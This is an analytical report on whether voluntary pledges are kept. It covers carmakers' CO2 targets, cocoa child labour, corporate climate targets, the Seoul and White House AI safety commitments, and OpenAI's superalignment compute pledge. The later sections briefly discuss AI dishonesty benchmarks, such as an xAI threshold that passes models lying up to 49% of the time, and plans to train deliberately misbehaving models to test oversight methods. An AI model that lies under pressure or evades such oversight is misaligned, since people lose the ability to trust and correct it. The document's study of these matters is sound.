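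In 2003 the industry did better than its target range, so it passed the one test whose failure was supposed to prompt a review. But its average was already five grams above where steady cuts towards the 2008 goal would have put it. ACEA had warned that progress would start slowly, because new engines and cleaner fuels took time to reach the market. To catch up, carmakers needed cuts of about 3% a year, but over the next three years they averaged 0.6% a year. An anonymous EU source told Just Auto, in *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*, that it was "pretty common knowledge within the commission, but it's politically incorrect to say it" that the industry would miss the goal. The source expected an average of 145 to 148 grams in 2008, which proved too optimistic.

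By the deadline, the European carmakers had made about 73% of the cut they had promised. The Japanese and Korean companies came very close to their target, but they had an extra year, during which the recession changed what people bought. The 2009 averages were 141.8 grams for the Korean companies, 142.6 for the Japanese and 145.1 for the European.

Governments had also neglected their part of the plan, which included taxes that favoured efficient cars. The European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) notes that ministers had still not adopted a 2005 proposal on car taxes, and that new cars had become much bigger and more powerful. This only partly excuses the carmakers, because their association, ACEA, had assumed in 1998 that it could reach 140 grams without extra tax measures.

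### Fines, and cars built for the test

In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the voluntary agreement had not succeeded and announced that it would propose a law. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gave every manufacturer its own target, which depended on the weight of its cars and was meant to produce an average of 130 grams. The Commission had to publish each company's result every year. It also had to fine companies that exceeded their targets, at these rates for each car sold:

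- €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second and €25 for the third
- €95 for every further gram
- from 2019, €95 for every gram, including the first

A company that sold a million cars and was five grams over its target would owe €235 million under the first scale and €475 million under the second.

New cars averaged 127 grams in 2013, so the industry met the 2015 target two years early, according to Zemo Partnership's *EC welcomes new data* (2014). Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, credited the legislation. By 2015 the average was 119.6 grams, according to the European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016). Official emissions fell by about 1% a year until 2007 and by 3% a year from 2008 to 2017, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*.

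The target was not very demanding, though. In 2012 it counted only 65% of each company's cars, and the Commission calculated that the industry had already met that requirement in 2009, the year the law passed. Legislators had also loosened the older goal of 120 grams. Its deadline had slipped to 2012, and they left the last ten grams to measures such as better tyres and biofuels.

A bigger problem was that the figures came from laboratory tests, and cars emit more on the road. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), a study by a research group on clean transport, used data on about 1.3 million vehicles and found that the gap had grown from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. Official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams over those years. Adding the gap gives the emissions on the road:

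- 2001: 170 × 1.08 = 184 grams
- 2017: 119 × 1.39 = 165 grams

The official figure fell by 30% and the road figure by only 10%.

Some gap is normal, because drivers use air conditioning and sit in traffic. But the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) attributes the increase mainly to manufacturers exploiting loopholes in a test procedure from the 1970s. The gap widened by nine percentage points between 2001 and 2009, under the voluntary agreement. It widened by another 22 points in the eight years after the law passed, as Goodhart's law would predict once a gram in the laboratory was worth up to €95 a car. Emissions on the road fell by about 7% between 2001 and 2009 and by less than 7% over the next ten years, so by that measure the first decade under the law was no better than the voluntary years.

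The EU has since closed about half of the gap with a new test, compulsory for new models from September 2017, and since 2021 every new car has had to carry a meter that records the fuel it burns. But carmakers have begun to widen the gap again. Russel (2024), in *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim*, reports that the gap under the new test grew from 8% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022. The gap is largest for plug-in hybrids. The auditors cite data from about 122,000 of them, which emitted 139 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road and 40 in the laboratory.

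The law changed what companies built only after legislators tightened it. Road emissions began to fall steadily in 2020, when a much stricter target of 95 grams took effect. Electric cars, which emit no CO2 in a laboratory or on a road, rose from 2.2% of new registrations in 2019 to 13.5% in 2022. Fines totalled only about €20 million from 2013 to 2019, mostly for makers of luxury sports cars, but came to almost €500 million for 2020 alone. The auditors estimate that the 2020 fines could have reached €13 billion without the law's concessions, such as letting makers count a low-emission car more than once.

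### Cocoa and child labour

In 2001, news reports of child slavery on West African cocoa farms caused an outcry in the United States. Eliot Engel, a member of Congress, tried to require labels showing whether a product was free of child labour. The chocolate industry fought the requirement, according to the Child Labor Coalition's *Chocolate companies must do more to reduce widespread child labor*. Engel and Senator Tom Harkin then brought the companies into a voluntary agreement, the Harkin-Engel Protocol. Nestlé, Hershey, Mars and others promised to eradicate "the worst forms of child labor" from their West African supplies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020).

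The first deadline was 2005. When it passed, the parties moved it to 2008 and then to 2010, a campaigner told DW. In 2010 the industry, the US Department of Labor and the governments of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire replaced eradication with a cut of 70% by 2020. ConfectioneryNews' *NORC final report released* (2020) explains that the new goal applied "in the aggregate" to the cocoa sectors of both countries. It therefore set no target for any particular company's supplies, so no company could miss it alone.

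The research organisation NORC measured the result in a project funded with about $3.5 million from the Department of Labor (Kysia, Sadhu and Onyango, *Assessing Progress in Reducing Child Labor in Cocoa Production*, 2020). Child labour among farming households in the cocoa areas had risen from 31% in 2008 to 45% in 2019 (Whoriskey, *Report finds that chocolate industry still relies on more than a million*, 2020). The 70% cut, applied to the 2008 rate, would have lowered it to about 9%. Nearly all the child labourers did hazardous work, such as using sharp tools or handling farm chemicals.

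The industry's best defence is that cocoa production grew by 62% over the period, according to WBCSD's *Children as young as five still exposed to hazardous work*, and that the increase in child labour came early. The rate among cocoa-growing households was stable between 2013 and 2019, according to Confectionery Production's *NORC study on child labour in Ghana and Ivory Coast cocoa production*. Without the industry's projects, the rate might have kept rising. But the comparison starts seven years after the companies signed, so it cannot show whether the original promise had any effect. The companies also depended on others. They buy cocoa from family-run farms and could pay more or inspect more, but they could not build the region's schools.

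### A pledge that was met

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals. The goals were cuts of 33% by the end of 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988, according to *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*. More than 1,200 companies joined the EPA's 33/50 programme. Total releases of the 17 chemicals had halved by 1994, a year early.

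The EPA could monitor releases through an existing register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Industrial plants had to report their releases of listed chemicals to it, and the EPA published the figures for each plant. The plants supplied these figures themselves, so errors and manipulation were possible. But a journalist or neighbour could look up a single factory and see whether its reported releases had fallen, which nobody could do with the carmakers' reports.

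Estimates of how much of the cut the programme caused range from most of it to none. Economists compared about 20,000 plants using difference-in-differences and several other estimators, and found that participants had reduced the harm from their releases by as much as 66% while the programme ran. Other researchers followed individual plants whose parent companies had joined, and found that releases fell at these plants too, but found no evidence that taking part had caused the fall.

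One reason for the disagreement is that companies chose whether to join, and those already cutting their releases had the most to gain. The 1988 baseline made this worse. Suppose a plant released 100 tonnes in 1988 and 70 in 1990, perhaps because it cut releases after bad publicity when the register came out. If it joined in 1991, it needed to cut only three more tonnes to reach the first goal, yet the programme would appear to have caused the whole 33% cut. Companies could also reduce their reported releases by recycling more chemicals without using less of them.

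Regulation is another possible cause. Companies knew that strict air pollution standards would apply to some of these chemicals from 2000, so they had reason to act early whether or not they joined. Innes and Sam (2008) found that regulators scrutinised participants less, which was a more immediate benefit. Their evidence supports the view that companies joined expecting this, and that regulators got lower pollution in exchange.

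### How the threat of a law works

Regulators in Europe and Japan can use the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes, as Vidovic and Khanna (2011) point out. A company will make a pledge if it costs less than the trouble it prevents:

cost of the pledge < (chance of a law without it − chance of a law with it) × cost of the law

Suppose a law would cost a company €500 million and a pledge lowers the chance of it from 60% to 20%. The pledge is worth up to €200 million to the company. After signing, the company compares the cost of keeping the promise with the risk of breaking it. If breaking it would raise the chance of a law only from 20% to 30%, keeping it is worth just €50 million. A company can therefore sincerely intend to comply when it signs and later find that complying costs more than it is worth.

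The carmakers' record fits this account. Average emissions fell by 1.8% a year between 1995 and 2000, while the EU was considering limits and then negotiating the agreement. They fell by 1% a year from 2000 to 2006, when the agreement protected the industry from new rules, and by 3.1% a year from 2006 to 2009, while the Commission was preparing its law. The financial crisis and subsidies for scrapping old cars contributed to the last figure, so the law was probably not the only cause. In the cocoa case, the companies faced a labelling requirement before they signed, and afterwards each missed deadline led only to a new one.

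A regulator's attention may matter more than the pledge. When Ohio officials invited plants to join a similar scheme, the Tox-Minus Initiative, those plants cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined.

### A thousand emissions targets

Jiang and colleagues followed 1,041 companies with 2020 emissions targets, a better guide to how corporate promises usually end than three well-known pledges. They found the companies in the records of CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate reports, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from the company's own operations or from the energy it bought. Together the companies produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions, and the average target was a cut of about 24%.

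The researchers counted a target as met if the company reported reaching it, as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had fallen short, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it earlier without reporting success. By these definitions, more than three times as many targets disappeared as failed.

The pandemic does not explain why the targets disappeared, because only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020. Companies whose targets disappeared had been more likely to lag behind in earlier years. In the energy industry, only two companies missed their targets, but about 39% let theirs disappear.

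In countries that required companies to publish environmental information, 34% of the targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure to succeed may see less harm in dropping a target than in missing it. Another possible explanation is that companies elsewhere reported successes that were less genuine. Failures and disappearances were both rarer in countries with a freer press.

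Newspapers mostly repeated what companies told them. Twelve companies issued press releases, all announcing successes, and all twelve got coverage. In total, the press reported on 48 successes but on none of the pledges that disappeared.

The researchers also tested several explanations for why investors and rating agencies hardly reacted to missed targets. Investors might have known about the failures in advance, forgiven companies for missing ambitious targets, made allowances for Covid-19 or thought emissions unimportant in some industries. None of these explained the result. The only penalty they found was a lower environmental score from one rating agency for companies that had missed unambitious targets.

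The study probably overstates companies' success. It relies on what they told CDP, though the researchers checked that those claiming success had cut their emissions more than those that failed. It also leaves out companies that stopped reporting, some of which may have had targets to hide. Because companies chose their own targets, the 61% success rate is weak evidence of how much they changed.

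Dated climate targets have nonetheless become normal for large companies. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed one in 2025, and warns that many are at risk. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, and suspect that some had noticed that nobody checks whether targets are met.

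### What to look for in a pledge

The first question about a voluntary pledge is who measures the result. The carmakers' figures came from official tests, which was better than taking the industry's word, but companies learned to improve their test results without improving their cars. A good indicator is hard to improve without doing what the company promised. It should also be published for each company, because an industry average gives no single company a reason to act.

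The baseline should be the last level measured before the announcement, along with the trend up to then. An earlier baseline, as in the 33/50 programme, credits companies for work they did before the pledge. If nobody measures the starting point until years after the promise, as with cocoa, nobody can tell what the promise achieved. A promise to publish a document, like the one AI companies made in Seoul, needs no baseline, but someone outside the company still has to decide what counts as the document.

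A threat of law is most credible when legislators say in advance what result, at what date, would lead them to act. The Commission did this for the carmakers in 1998, but it used the industry's cautious estimate as the test. If the test had been equal yearly cuts toward 140 grams, the carmakers would have failed it in 2003, and the Commission could have started work on a law four years earlier.

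## The Seoul commitments to publish AI safety frameworks by February 2025

The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 each promised to publish their own safety framework, so anyone can check whether a particular company has done so. European carmakers, by contrast, shared one target, so no single company could miss it. By March 2025, the month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published a framework, but only about half of those frameworks contain all the main elements the companies had promised.

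### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The UK and Republic of Korea governments added names to the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened in Paris.

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments released in Seoul commits each company to:

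1. set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
2. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft
3. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
4. "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds

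For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies when a model can give a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces this threshold.

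Each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Home governments contribute only "as appropriate". The fourth promise is the strongest, but a company can avoid having to act on it by setting its thresholds high. Two other clauses limit this freedom, because the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that they would publicly explain any change of approach. However, the governments did not appoint anyone to check that the companies keep these promises.

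Some companies had a head start. The UK government asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", so the deadline required no new document from Anthropic, which had published the first framework in September 2023.

### Twelve frameworks

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from March 2025, shows how the signatories stood a few weeks after the deadline:

| Status in March 2025 | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
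|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a draft | xAI | |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had written a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

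The public deadline probably sped up the work by pushing companies to finish policies they might otherwise have put off. METR's first report on these policies, in August 2024, examined three of them, and seven months later there were twelve. xAI dated its draft 10 February, the day the summit opened. Some companies may also have been preparing for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, which were due to apply from August 2025.

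Signing did not always lead to a framework, though. None of the three Chinese signatories published one, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed.

Some of the companies without a framework may have an excuse, because the commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. IBM and Samsung could argue that they had no such model and therefore no severe risks to describe. The argument is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, whose main business is building large general-purpose models.

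The number of frameworks has barely changed since. METR still counted 12 in December 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the 20 signatories have failed to honour the commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. Unless one of the other six has published since December 2025, the total in late 2026 is still 12 out of 20.

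### Publishing what they promised

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors technology companies, checked what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed. Nine days after the deadline, it announced grades for the first 16 signatories (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six had published no framework for severe risks, so the other four of the ten, including Meta and xAI, must have published one that fell short.

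METR's December 2025 report allows a second check, because it records which elements each framework contains:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

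The first three elements correspond to the core of the Seoul promise. Of the 20 signatories, 12 published a framework, but only six (Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) included all three elements. A stricter reader might count fewer, because the Midas Project had judged that Meta failed at least one component. METR records only whether an element appears, so a framework that vaguely mentions halting development counts the same as one that explains exactly when the company would stop.

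In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, measured how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored all twelve on 65 criteria, many adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

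The companies had not promised in Seoul to manage risk as nuclear operators do, so a low score does not by itself mean a broken promise. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To see what was already feasible, they took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion and averaged these. The average was 54%, three times the median company's score, so companies could improve a lot just by adopting what their competitors had already written.

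They found that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that no framework scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. It is hard to assess whether a model has breached a threshold defined with words like "severe" or "acceptable". Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change, although the signatories had agreed in Seoul to give their reasons.

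### Following what they published

Finding out whether a company follows its framework is much harder, because most of the evidence is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These ratings are based partly on the companies' answers to a survey, which the institute says it cannot independently verify.

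OpenAI's survey answers show that it can be hard to tell whether a company has broken its commitments. The company disclosed that outside experts finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. Companies promised in Seoul to assess risks before deploying a model, but the Seoul text does not define deployment. Whether OpenAI kept this promise depends on whether internal use counts as deployment and on what its own staff had tested before that use began.

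The promise to stop has also had no clear public test. A company could keep it without halting anything, either because it never reached a threshold or because it reached one and found adequate safeguards. Outsiders would see the same thing if the company had quietly decided that a weak safeguard was good enough.

### xAI's own deadline

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft that left out much of what the company had promised. The draft listed benchmarks (standard tests of a model) but gave each threshold as "X%", with an example beside it. xAI wrote that it would choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds for malicious use in a later version, and that its plans for assessing loss of control over AI were not fully developed.

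xAI missed its 10 May 2025 deadline for the later version of its safety framework, and The Midas Project noticed, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

The three-month delay changed little about one of the most important thresholds. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In the February draft, xAI's example threshold was a rate of lying below 50%. In August the threshold was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2", according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, so a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. AI Lab Watch argued that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues harmful goals of its own. This is one critic's view, but xAI's own draft described MASK only as an example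 of a test for risk factors.

xAI did better with legal dates. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI (2025) dated a renamed version of its framework 31 December, one day earlier. xAI (2026) followed on 30 June with a version that uses terms from the EU's code of practice. By then the company had a finished document to revise, which is easier than writing a first one, so the threat of penalties was probably not the only reason it was on time.

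### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, before the Seoul commitments, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, most of them without a deadline. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

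The White House said that the companies had chosen to act immediately, and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments therefore had a start and a vague end, but no date for checking the results. Their scope was also loose. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company behind the leaders might have had nothing to do. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best.

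Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, chose their own cut-off date of 31 December 2024. They used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to that date for evidence that the company had done what each indicator described, which gave 480 scores of one or zero.

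Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. All six members in the study scored at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Together, the 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other 11 companies scored zero.

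A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding that a company did nothing. There are several reasons why a company might score zero on weight security:

- It does not protect its weights.
- It protects them but keeps its methods secret, since a description could help thieves.
- It described its methods in a document that the researchers did not find.
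- It builds few models of its own and has little to protect.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities. They also point out that the companies had committed to publishing information in only one of the eight areas, public reporting. If the companies' documents are accurate, 17% is therefore a minimum, and the true figure could be far higher. They defend their method by arguing that companies that made such public promises can reasonably be expected to show how they kept them.

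A score of one can overstate what a company has done, because it relies on the company's description of its own work. The scores also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because nobody measured what the companies were doing before July 2023. A large company with an established security team would have scored well on some indicators without signing anything.

The Seoul deadline made scrutiny faster and simpler by comparison. The Midas Project could publish its grades within nine days because every signatory had the same date and had promised a public document. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for future commitments, such as a report from each company, six months after signing, on what it has done for each promise. Their 53% average and the 60% of Seoul signatories that published a framework measure different things, so they don't show which set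 of promises companies kept better.

Companies are still making voluntary commitments. At the White House around the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a joint commitment on frontier AI that provides for outside audits and oversight by company boards, according to *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reported that President Trump said the executives had agreed to establish voluntary standards. Outside audits could supply the evidence that the 2023 commitments lacked, if the companies publish the results.

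In December several of the same companies, along with Microsoft, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI development. LaCasse traces the principles to a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### Weak points in 2026

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies in six areas, one of which was their safety frameworks. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral, which had signed in Seoul but published no framework, got an F.

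One of the three weaknesses the reviewers found in most of the published frameworks was that thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would make a company strengthen its safeguards.

Many frameworks also give no one the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and Meta's board has no specified power over releases. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a model without the executives' approval. xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which the reviewers thought made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Independent audits were also rare, though Anthropic has committed to outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures.

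The most serious problem was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do, which is understandable if they think a pause would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if two companies each promise to pause only when the other does, both can continue without breaking their promises. In Seoul, each company had promised to stop if it could not control the risks, with no condition about competitors.

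The frameworks have therefore become longer and more detailed, but their most important promise has become weaker. Counting the published documents would not reveal this, nor would checking whether each framework has a section on pausing.

The grades depend on judgement, because the institute set no fixed weights within each area and averaged the reviewers' personal assessments. The institute also campaigns on AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The index is not fully independent confirmation of Stelling and colleagues' results, because it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess the frameworks, though different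 people did the grading. But the frameworks are public, so readers can check whether a company changed its pause pledge.

### From promise to law

Legislators have since required the largest developers to have safety frameworks. The voluntary commitments may have helped, because by 2025 lawmakers could point to a dozen existing frameworks as evidence that the requirement was practical.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
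|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published July 2025; the duties it covers began that August | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Signatories supply it to the EU's AI Office | Large developers must publish it and follow it | Large developers must publish it and follow it |
| Thresholds | Measurable, with at least one that the model has not reached | Company defines them and explains how it assesses them | Company describes in detail how it assesses dangerous abilities |
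| Reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. A company that signs the EU's voluntary code can use it to show that it complies, while one that doesn't must show this in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Mistral never published a safety framework, but because it signed the code, the EU's regulators can expect this kind of framework from it.

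The two state laws let the states enforce a company's own framework. In California, a company that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum for repeat violations is $3 million. Both are small compared with the European car fines. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

However, if the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, the company can lower its risk by writing weaker ones. A promise to "consider" pausing "as appropriate" is hard to break. The law may have given companies one more reason to soften their pause pledges, although Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, not the law, when it dropped its pledge in February 2026. The EU's code makes it harder to weaken a framework because it specifies what the framework must contain, including thresholds that regulators can measure.

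The California and New York laws apply only to large developers, so smaller signatories of the Seoul commitments may never have to publish anything. Zhang and colleagues note that China requires security assessments before companies offer AI services to the public but does not require companies to maintain a framework for catastrophic risks. They recommend that it add this requirement. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues think only Congress can generally override such laws.

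### Legal dates move too

A date in a law is harder to miss quietly than a date in a company's promise, but legislators can change it. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that employers use to choose job applicants. These were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Officials argued that companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late.

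The delay did not change the duties for general-purpose models that the code of practice covers. The Commission also had to propose the new dates publicly and get the European Parliament and national governments to agree to them, whereas a company can let its own deadline pass without anyone's approval.

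## OpenAI's 2023 pledge on alignment research and its 2026 target for an AI research assistant

The Seoul commitments required little more than a document from each AI company. OpenAI has also set itself two much harder goals with deadlines. In July 2023 it promised to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI far smarter than people. In October 2025 it set a target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It disbanded the team working on the first goal after ten months, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had met the second.

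### A four-year deadline for alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. In 2023 companies did this largely by having people judge a model's answers and training the model on those judgements. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) warned that this would stop working once models were much smarter than the people judging them, which OpenAI thought could happen within the decade. The company set up a team to work on the problem, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

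The pledge combined an outcome target with an input target. OpenAI aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" by July 2027, and committed 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort over the four years. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

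The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To check that system, the researchers would use other AI models to help judge work that people find hard to assess. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether their tests caught them.

In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This was a demanding test, because outsiders would judge whether OpenAI had succeeded. OpenAI also warned that it might fail.

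### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining team members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. A few days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in which half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never got anything close to 20%.

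According to these sources, the team drew its computing power from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

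A later, more precise estimate in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. William Saunders (2024), a former employee, similarly told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

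### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The table shows how much the team would have received under each reading, with 100 units representing one year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due after ten months |
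|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.8 |

A team that received between 1% and 2% would have had 0.8 to 1.7 units when OpenAI disbanded it. That is at most a tenth of what the most generous reading required and less than half of what the 5% reading required, but it is on schedule under the last reading. OpenAI could therefore refuse most of the team's requests without clearly breaking its promise before 2027.

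The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they fix the amount at its July 2023 level while AI companies' computing power grows very quickly. Suppose OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. Twenty units would then be 2.5% of what the company used in the fourth year. If OpenAI had promised 20% of its capacity each year, it would have had to provide 300 units over the four years, 15 times as much as under either of the smaller readings.

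### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theoretical work for more powerful ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm.

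The merger left nobody with the specific job of meeting the July 2027 deadline, though there is a reasonable case for it. OpenAI's current chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete advances in alignment have been closely intertwined with general AI progress.

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% pledge, what steps it was taking and, if it would not, what the real percentage was. Their letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) referred to 20% of the company's "computing resources", leaving out that the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise "over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then said in a post, reproduced by NDTV, that the 20% was for safety efforts across the entire company.

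This redefined the promise. OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could fairly say that the computing power was never meant for just one team. But it had promised the 20% for aligning superintelligence, and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models, such as preventing misuse and bias. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

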